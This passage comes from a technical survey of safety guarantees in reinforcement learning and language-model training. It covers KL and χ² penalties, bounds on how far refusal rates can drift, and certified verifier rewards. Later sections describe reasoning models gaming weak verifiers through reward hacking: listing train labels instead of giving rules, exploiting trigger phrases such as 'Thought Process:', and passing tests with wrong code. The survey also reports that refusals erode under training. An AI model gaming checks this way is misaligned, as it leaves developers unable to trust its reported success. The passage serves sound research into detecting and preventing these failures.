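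Their theorem also concerns returns. It gives a condition under which replacing risky actions improves learning, but it does not bound the number of failures. It assumes that in any state the recovery policy chooses a safe action with probability at least $1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{rec}}$, and that safe actions are better for the task on average. The first assumption cannot hold in states where failure is already unavoidable. Tao and colleagues call a state *potentially unsafe* if no violation has occurred yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. A recovery policy that takes control only after the ball has started rolling off the table cannot prevent the fall, so the world model has to predict far enough ahead.

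A frozen world model may also miss new kinds of failure. In simulation, Li and colleagues collected failures by adding noise to the offline policy's actions. These examples suit the start of online training well, but they may not resemble the failures of the updated policy. Suppose an arm's updated policy proposes an action that would break an object in 20 of every 1,000 attempts, and the recovery policy prevents 95% of the breakages the model detects. With a detection rate of 90%, about 3 objects still break, which is within the earlier limit of 5. If the updates lead to unfamiliar breaking actions and detection falls to 50%, more than 10 objects break, even though neither safety component has changed.

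Cao and colleagues keep the offline policy frozen, train a second policy beside it, and choose between the two policies' proposed actions by estimated value, so the offline policy's behaviour remains available throughout online training. The choice still depends on learned estimates, and they warn that their world model's prediction errors can increase safety risks when the task changes.

### What "provably safe" means here

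*Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the 2026 version of the RLPD-GX paper. The theorem in the 2025 version is that guarded value updates converge. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most $D$, one round of updates reduces the largest difference to at most $\gamma D$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 1 falls below 0.1 after 22 rounds.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one permitted action in every state. It does not depend on which actions the rule permits, so learning would converge just as reliably under a rule that allowed only the actions that smash the object.

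The safety claim is that the robot never causes harm because it executes only permitted actions, and permitted actions never cause harm. The first premise follows from the design, but the second is an assumption about the rule, the sensors that report the state and the motors that carry out the command. That assumption is reasonable for a rule such as a speed limit or a fixed boundary. It is much harder to justify for a rule learned from data, which, like a value estimate, can be wrong where data are thin. The Seaquest result also shows that permitted behaviour and safe behaviour can differ, since violations still occurred in a test with boundaries the policy had not seen before.

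Online updates can increase the harm caused by a gap in the rule. Suppose the rule limits speed but not grip strength, each attempt takes 20 steps, and the policy uses a crushing grip once in every 10,000 steps. It then breaks about 2 objects per 1,000 attempts. If a stronger grip also picks up objects more reliably, online updates will reinforce it. Once the policy uses a crushing grip once in every 1,000 steps, it breaks about 20 objects per 1,000 attempts without taking a forbidden action.

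A developer can test the policy and its guard together and count these breakages regardless of what the rule permits. Under the exact binomial bound, the arm must make 598 attempts without a breakage to show with 95% confidence that it breaks at most 5 objects per 1,000 attempts. If the learner then receives another update, those results will apply only to an earlier policy.

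## Language models trained to stay near a reference model

Nobody has a rule that can check everything a language model might write, as a speed limit can for a robot arm's movements. Developers therefore often rely on the KL penalty to keep the model near a reference model that may already refuse harmful requests. The penalty can limit how much the model's behaviour changes, but it does not make the reward more accurate.

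### Direct preference optimisation and its coefficient

Written out for a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective given earlier is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength, earlier written $\tau$. The policy that maximises $F$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

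To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$, and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes

$$F(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so no other policy scores as high as $\pi^*$.

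Suppose the reference model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a precise one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the precise answer 23% of the time. The share rises to 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 99.96% at $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this result to train a model on recorded preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$. DPO assumes that people prefer $y_+$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_+)-r(y_-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Writing each reward in terms of the policy makes $\beta \log Z$ cancel, which leaves

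$$\max_\pi \sum \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-)}\right).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly a preference changes the model. If people choose one response over another 73% of the time, the preferred response's reward is higher by 1. DPO then trains the model to multiply the reference model's odds of that response against the other by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A higher $\beta$ normally keeps the model closer to its reference, which is why Sahoo and colleagues varied it to compare more and less conservative starts. But if the dataset has only one comparison for a pair of responses, the sum that DPO maximizes keeps rising as the odds grow, whatever the value of $\beta$.

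### A weak form of pessimism

The objective deducts $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ from the reward of each response, so it lowers the score of a policy that favours responses the reference model rarely gives. This resembles the deduction for uncertainty in pessimistic value iteration. If the preference data came from the reference model, rare responses also have the least data.

But the KL penalty grows much more slowly than the uncertainty in the estimated reward. A policy that always gives one response incurs a penalty of $4.6\beta$ if the reference model gives that response 1% of the time, and $9.2\beta$ if it does so 0.01% of the time. The rarer response appears about a hundredth as often in the data, so the sampling error in its estimated reward is about ten times as large, but the penalty only doubles. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues,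 2024) argues that KL penalties are for this reason too weak to prevent a policy from overfitting to errors in its reward, and that methods such as DPO therefore need data that cover every candidate policy.

A KL penalty also does little about errors in responses the reference model already gives often. Suppose the reference model gives a confident wrong answer 30% of the time and a reward model overrates it. A policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.12, which a modest error in the reward can outweigh.

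### What closeness guarantees

A small KL divergence does guarantee something about refusals. A refusal rate is the total probability of a set of responses, so it cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two models. By Pinsker's inequality,

$$\big|P_\pi(\text{refusal}) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal})\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

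At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the refusal rate can change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 1, so it no longer constrains the refusal rate.

A developer who knows the reference model's refusal rate can calculate a tighter limit. The KL divergence between the two models' refusal rates, treated as two-outcome distributions, cannot exceed the divergence between their full response distributions. The table shows both limits for a reference model that refuses a harmful prompt 98% of the time.

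| KL divergence on the prompt | Lowest refusal rate by Pinsker's inequality | Lowest refusal rate by the sharper calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 88% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 nats | 48% | 72.6% |
| 2 nats | 0% | 32.9% |
| 4 nats | 0% | 0% |

Long responses use up this allowance quickly. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a response of 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats per token reaches 10 nats. With that much divergence, an updated model could comply every time even if its reference model complied only once in 22,000 attempts. If the first ten tokens determine whether the model refuses, only their 0.1 nats count, and the refusal rate can change by at most 0.22. This limit is less useful for a reasoning model, which may write hundreds of tokens before it refuses or complies.

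An average over prompts can also hide large changes. If a model completely stopped refusing one harmful prompt in 200, with a divergence of 3.9 nats on each of those prompts, and stayed the same on the rest, the average divergence would be about 0.02 nats. If a developer keeps replacing the reference model with the latest version, the permitted changes add up, as they do with repeated baselines. Ten stages of 0.02 nats each can change a refusal rate by a total of 1.

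Closeness can carry some accuracy of the reward over to the new policy, provided that someone has measured that accuracy on the reference model's responses. If the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between them can grow by at most the same square root:

$$J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) \ge J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big|r_{\mathrm{proxy}}-r_{\mathrm{true}}\big| - \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

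If proxy and true scores differ by 0.05 on reference responses and the policy diverges from the reference model by 0.02 nats, a proxy score of 0.80 guarantees a true score of at least 0.65. At a divergence of 2 nats, the guaranteed minimum falls below zero.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The last inequality needs bounded rewards, because otherwise one very rare response can dominate the average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

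Suppose the reference model's responses exceed a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise copies the reference. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward for any large $t$. At $t = 10{,}000$, the policy produces one of these unusually high-reward responses once in 1,000 responses, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.01 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. If the reference probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats for any large $t$.

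Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The proxy reward rises without limit while the true reward stays near the reference model's. The policy need not become much worse than the reference model, and Pinsker's inequality still limits how far its refusal rate can move from the reference model's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and unbounded, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

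They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the Starling reward model, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding 13.35 nats of divergence from the reference model, so they found no sign of the problem in these models. Even if a low-divergence policy with a huge reward exists, the optimiser may not find it during training.

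Verifiers have since made this objection less pressing for maths and code, where *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes training on automatically checked answers as a leading method. The reward is usually 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the policy cannot produce a huge gain. But the policy can still exploit the verifier's mistakes. Suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, the reference model gives a particular wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is only 0.007, against a reward of 1.

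### The χ² penalty

The proposed replacement for the KL penalty charges for the probability ratio itself, where the KL penalty charges for its logarithm. Write

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right], \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = C^\pi - 1.$$

Huang and colleagues define the divergence as half this number, which only rescales $\beta$. $C^\pi$ is a coverage ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, and it determines how well a reward model's accuracy transfers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

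$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big|\hat r - r\big| \le \sqrt{C^\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}.$$

If the root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.05, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.10 when $C^\pi = 4$, and at most 0.50 when $C^\pi = 100$.

In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, but the χ² divergence stays at about 100, so the χ² penalty does not disappear. The χ² penalty also has limits, because the inequality needs a finite mean squared error. If the probability of a reward above $t$ falls only as $t^{-1.5}$, the χ² divergence of the same policy also shrinks towards zero.

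Huang and colleagues turn the idea into an offline method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace $\log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio, with $z + \log z$, and also clip extreme values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to 22,000. The χPO penalty limits the factor to about 11, ignoring constants.

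Their theorem limits the shortfall from any comparison policy $\pi$ to the order of

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $V_{\max}$ a limit on the reward differences that the candidate models imply, and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidates. As in earlier pessimistic bounds, only the coverage of the comparison policy matters. The pairs must come from the reference model, people's choices must follow the assumed formula, and the best penalised policy must be among the candidates. The right $\beta$ depends on the unknown $C^\pi$. A choice that does not require it gives a looser limit, which grows with $C^\pi$ instead of its square root. The theorem covers only the offline-trained policy.

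Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a bound that applies during online training. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the starting policy. If $G_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{true}}$ are the gains over that policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward, then

$$G_{\mathrm{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

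With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.35 when the χ² divergence is 1.44. When the divergence is 4, the same proxy gain could come with a true loss of 0.25. The bound holds for every policy that takes only actions the starting policy could take, so a developer can recompute it after each update. But estimating the correlation requires some measurements of the true reward.

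In a language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL and χ² penalties raised it to 16.81 and 16.94. Having some penalty mattered far more than its form, and the difference between the two forms was smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The researchers also used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength.

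In tasks with many steps, it made a larger difference whether the penalty compared only the policies' actions or also the states they reached. On a simulated insulin-dosing task, the starting policy scored −72.6. Training with the best KL penalty on actions gave a score of −73.4, while KL and χ² penalties on how often the policy reached each state and took each action there gave scores of −48.9 and −47.6, respectively. A small change in each dose can lead to very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a similar problem for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

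Some reasoning methods have since dropped the KL penalty. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that DAPO did so, and they trained their own strongest models without the penalty. A developer can still measure the divergence from the reference model after such training, but nothing in the objective keeps it small.

### Whether refusals survive reasoning training

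Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, published in November 2025, ask whether training on verified answers weakens refusals that a model learned earlier. Their theory starts from the optimum $\pi^*$. Let $s(y)$ be a safety score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a refusal and 0 for harmful help, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The optimum weights each reference response by $w$, so its average safety is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[sw]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the reference model's average gives

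$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the drift, although their proof gives an equality. If the reward is independent of safety, the covariance is zero and the average safety score stays the same.

Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous chemistry question 80% of the time. In another 10% of responses it gives a harmful answer that the verifier marks correct, and in the last 10% it gives a harmful answer that the verifier marks wrong. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy refuses 49% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it refuses less than once in 2,000 attempts. If the verifier gives every response to this question a reward of 0, the best policy is the reference model, which refuses 80% of the time.

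Cho and colleagues prove that when independence fails, the drift is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. Their training runs used $\beta = 0.0001$ for the 7-billion-parameter models and $\beta = 0.001$ for the 32-billion-parameter model. With a reward of 0 or 1, a penalty this weak makes the optimal policy put almost all its probability on correct answers. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, the χ² divergence is then about $1/p - 1$, and the bound is uninformative when $p$ is 0.5 or lower.

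A more basic problem is that the penalty applies only to prompts used in training. If those are all maths problems, the objective does not penalise divergence from the reference model on requests for dangerous help. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that improves its algebra can also change its refusals. Researchers therefore have to test how the model's responses to harmful prompts change.

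Cho and colleagues tested six models before and after verifier-based training, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The pooled rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after the training. For two models fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples, the rate rose by an average of about 25 points.

The fall in the pooled rate comes entirely from a maths model whose responses were initially harmful most of the time. The table weights the published rates by the number of prompts in each collection. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are training algorithms, and the "instruct" models had already been trained as assistants.

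| Starting model | Verifier-based training | Harmful responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model, 7B | Maths, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Maths model, 7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| General model, 7B | Maths, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Instruct model, 7B | Code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Instruct model, 7B | Maths, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Instruct model, 32B | Maths, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% |

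The instruct models matter most because they had the most safe behaviour to lose, and all three became somewhat more harmful. On the largest collection, the 32B model's rate of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. With 1,000 prompts, that difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier detects harmful content, not refusals, so vague answers can also lower the rate.

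The comparison with training on worked examples is confounded by how much each model learned. Verifier-based training raised the 32B model's score on a set of competition problems only from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the two models trained on worked examples reached 60.0% and 53.3%. Verifier-based training may preserve safety better, but the difference in safety could also be due to the model having learned less.

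Other work from 2025 reports more serious erosion. Cho and colleagues themselves cite studies by Kassianik and Karbasi and by Huang and co-authors as evidence that refusals weaken when reinforcement learning optimises a task reward. Tu and colleagues conclude from a literature review that attackers can get harmful answers from leading reasoning models at high rates, and that more attempts and longer contexts make this easier. Attributing this vulnerability to reasoning training would require comparing each model with the same model before that training.

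Tu and colleagues also report sharp drops in "refusal rates", but these mostly concern factual questions that a model declines to answer because it is unsure. On one such test, a 32B instruct model left 2,492 questions unanswered. A related model fine-tuned on reasoning examples left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Most of the drop therefore did not require reinforcement learning. A model that stops saying "I don't know" is less reliable, but it may still refuse to help someone make a weapon, so developers need to measure the two kinds of refusal separately.

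The evidence suggests that refusals often survive short verifier-based training with some losses, but that the usual objective does not ensure this. A developer could add harmful prompts to the training set and apply the KL penalty on them, so that the objective at least covers the refusals it is supposed to preserve.

### Certifying a verifier's reward

Some guarantees for verifier-based training do not rely on closeness to the reference model's behaviour. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues derived lower bounds on a trained model's expected verifier reward on new prompts from the same distribution as its training prompts. Because the model may have overfitted to its training prompts, the bounds are lower when the update to its parameters takes more bits to describe.

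A model can fit the quirks of its training prompts only if the range of possible updates is large enough to include one that suits them. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every possible update and divides the allowed error probability among them, with larger shares for updates that have shorter descriptions. Because a language model samples its tokens at random, the proof also treats each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the update and some random noise drawn in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ then satisfies

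$$R(h) \ge \hat R(h) - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + 2\ln B + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here $\hat R$ is the average reward on $m$ training prompts with $n$ responses each, and $B$ is the length of the description in bits.

The guarantee is useful only if the update is extremely small. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher model in the ordinary way, then trained a student to imitate it. They allowed the student to change only 3,984 numbers and rounded each to one of five values. For maths, the whole update took 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training prompts, the formula subtracts about 9 percentage points from the accuracy, and estimating the reward from a sample of 4,096 prompts subtracts another 2. An update 14,796 times as long, the average ratio of teacher to student, would subtract about 1,000 percentage points from an accuracy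 that cannot exceed 100%.

The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The accuracy guaranteed for each student was 6–11 points below the accuracy it achieved and 9–51 points above the original model's. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that models hundreds of times larger can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

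Because the theorem covers all updates at once, a developer can train further and calculate a new bound, as in the one-step bandit. The new bound is informative only if the new update also has a short description. The formula does not depend on how cautiously the model was trained, and the teachers were trained without a KL penalty.

A developer with fresh prompts does not need compression. Zhu and colleagues prove a simpler bound for a model chosen without looking at the test prompts. With 4,096 prompts and 64 responses to each, it subtracts only about 2.4 points at 95% confidence. The compressed bound no longer applies when the kind of prompt changes, but the simpler bound allows fresh prompts from a different distribution, as long as the verifier works on them. For example, a student trained on database queries had a guaranteed maths accuracy 4 points below the original model's measured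 accuracy.

All these bounds certify the average score the verifier gives, so any wrong answers it accepts count as successes. A high certified score in maths also doesn't measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. A developer could apply the simpler bound to refusals by collecting harmful prompts and giving a reward of 1 for each safe response. That would certify an average over similar prompts, but an attacker can search for prompts on which the model fails.

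Where no bound covers the risk, developers have to rely on a broader argument. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, concerns *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a model in reasoning training, the evidence might include refusal tests after each stage and the KL divergence on harmful prompts. The safety case would also need a limit on how much more training the model can receive before developers must repeat the tests.

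## Reward exploitation in reasoning tasks

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts inflates the certificates of Zhu and colleagues. It does more harm during training because it earns a reward, so the next update makes the policy more likely to produce it again.

### How training reinforces an accepted error

Developers train reasoning models largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in these rewards and describe the usual procedure. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses. The verifier compares each response with an answer key, or runs it against tests, and returns a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the rewards into advantages,

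$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts four of the policy's eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one, that response has an advantage of about 2.65. A lone accepted response is therefore reinforced most strongly, and on a hard problem it may well be wrong. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

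A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is like an overestimated action, with an estimated value of 1 and a true value of 0. More online data does not correct the estimate, because the verifier also supplies the rewards in that data, as the frozen proxy did in the bandit example.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such answers spread. They divide responses into correct ones, accepted wrong ones and rejected ones, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The expected reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, so exchanging correct answers for accepted wrong ones doesn't change it. Let $q = p_H/p$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Under exact gradient ascent on the reward,

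$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\big[v\cdot w + q\,\|v\|^2\big],$$

where $v = \nabla\log(p_H/p_G)$ and $w = \nabla\log(p_G/p_N)$ are gradients with respect to the policy's parameters. The last term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors get more reinforcement when they are already common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

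In the simplest policy, with one adjustable score for each kind of response, the bracket equals $2q-1$. Accepted errors then increase relative to correct answers whenever they make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. The table shows a hypothetical policy over time, starting with 10% correct answers and 20% accepted errors.

| Point in training | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Average reward |
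|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Early | 17% | 60% | 23% | 0.77 |
| Later | 13% | 80% | 7% | 0.93 |
| Late | 8% | 90% | 2% | 0.98 |

The share of correct answers rises at first because they replace rejected ones. Once few rejected answers remain, accepted wrong answers start to replace correct ones. The reward rises throughout. If the starting shares of correct answers and accepted wrong answers were swapped, correct answers would become dominant instead.

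Real networks share parameters between kinds of response, so correctness can decline even when errors are not a majority of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues simulated bandits in which errors initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness improved at 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Some verifier errors do not depend on what the response contains. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers at random and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. The average reward for a correct answer is then higher than for a wrong one by

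$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, correct answers earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.10. The reward signal is weaker than it would be without these errors, but it still favours correct answers. If $J$ were negative, training would favour wrong answers.

Training can succeed despite a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a set of maths problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so $J$ alone doesn't predict the result.

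Verifier errors that depend on the response are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which accuracy fell to 0.6% when the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

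Similar failures occur without planted triggers. In another study in the survey, the language model judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and by the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

How often a verifier accepts wrong answers depends on what it checks. According to the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Tests for code also tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair problems, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

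### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a learnable error of this kind in commercial reasoning models. Their tasks describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer labels every listed train correctly, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 is eastbound" and so on) passes without giving a rule.

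To expose such answers, Helff and colleagues use *isomorphic perturbation testing*. They take a single answer from the model and check it twice:

1. They check it against the original task.
2. They give every train and car a new name, leave colours and other attributes unchanged, and check the same answer again.

The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose weights and full reasoning are private.

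The models that had received verifier-based training (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3) produced shortcuts, while those that had not (the GPT-4 family and Ministral) produced none. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts when given more time to reason, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers presented a list as a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it contained any of several named cars.

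These model families differ in more than their training rewards, so comparing them is not enough to establish what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with the Olmo 3 method, changing only the verifier. When the original check was the reward, the model's score on that check rose above its score under renaming, and the gap kept growing. Gupta and Joshi say the gap began at about step 250 and was 3.5 points on a ten-point scale at step 500. When the renaming check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts in that experiment, though the experiment covers only one family of logic puzzles.

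An answer could also pass both checks by describing each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours, lengths and loads, because renaming doesn't change those attributes. Such an answer would be no better than a list of the eastbound trains at predicting the direction of a new train. Detecting it would require testing it on trains that the model had not seen.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

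A verifier that accepts wrong answers does not always lead to worse performance. Zhang (July 2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python programming tasks with about three tests each. In one group of runs, the model was rewarded for passing the original tests. In the other, it was rewarded for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task, which replaced the originals. The two groups used the same tasks, random seeds and training budget, with five runs of 400 steps each.

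The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On held-out tasks, however, the models trained with the larger test set scored only 0.2 points higher. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The bound also held for two other model families of similar size.

Zhang's exploratory analysis suggests why the leak had so little effect. Accepted errors were as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest group of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The policy can reuse a habit of listing labels or opening with a certain phrase across tasks, but not a program that happens to pass three weak tests for one task.

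The larger test set is also an imperfect measure of correctness. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the first model family that had failed the extra tests and found that only about 48% were wrong. The rest had failed because of problems with the tests. The two test sets have little overlap, so the experiment compares one verifier with a far more thorough one, rather than a faulty test suite with a repaired copy.

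The result applies to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for a few hundred steps. A more capable model might learn a reusable strategy of recognising weak tests and writing code aimed at them. Zhang explicitly leaves open whether accepted errors would grow at a larger scale.

Developers can look for such leaks before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted where training would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewarded errors. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, proposes testing a verifier with many deliberately wrong answers, but tries this mainly on toy verifiers and does not train a language model.

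### An exact check of the model's reasons

Zhang had to use a second set of tests as the measure of truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision.

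The true reward combines *precision*, the share of cited features that matter, and *recall*, the share of a sufficient reason that the model cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

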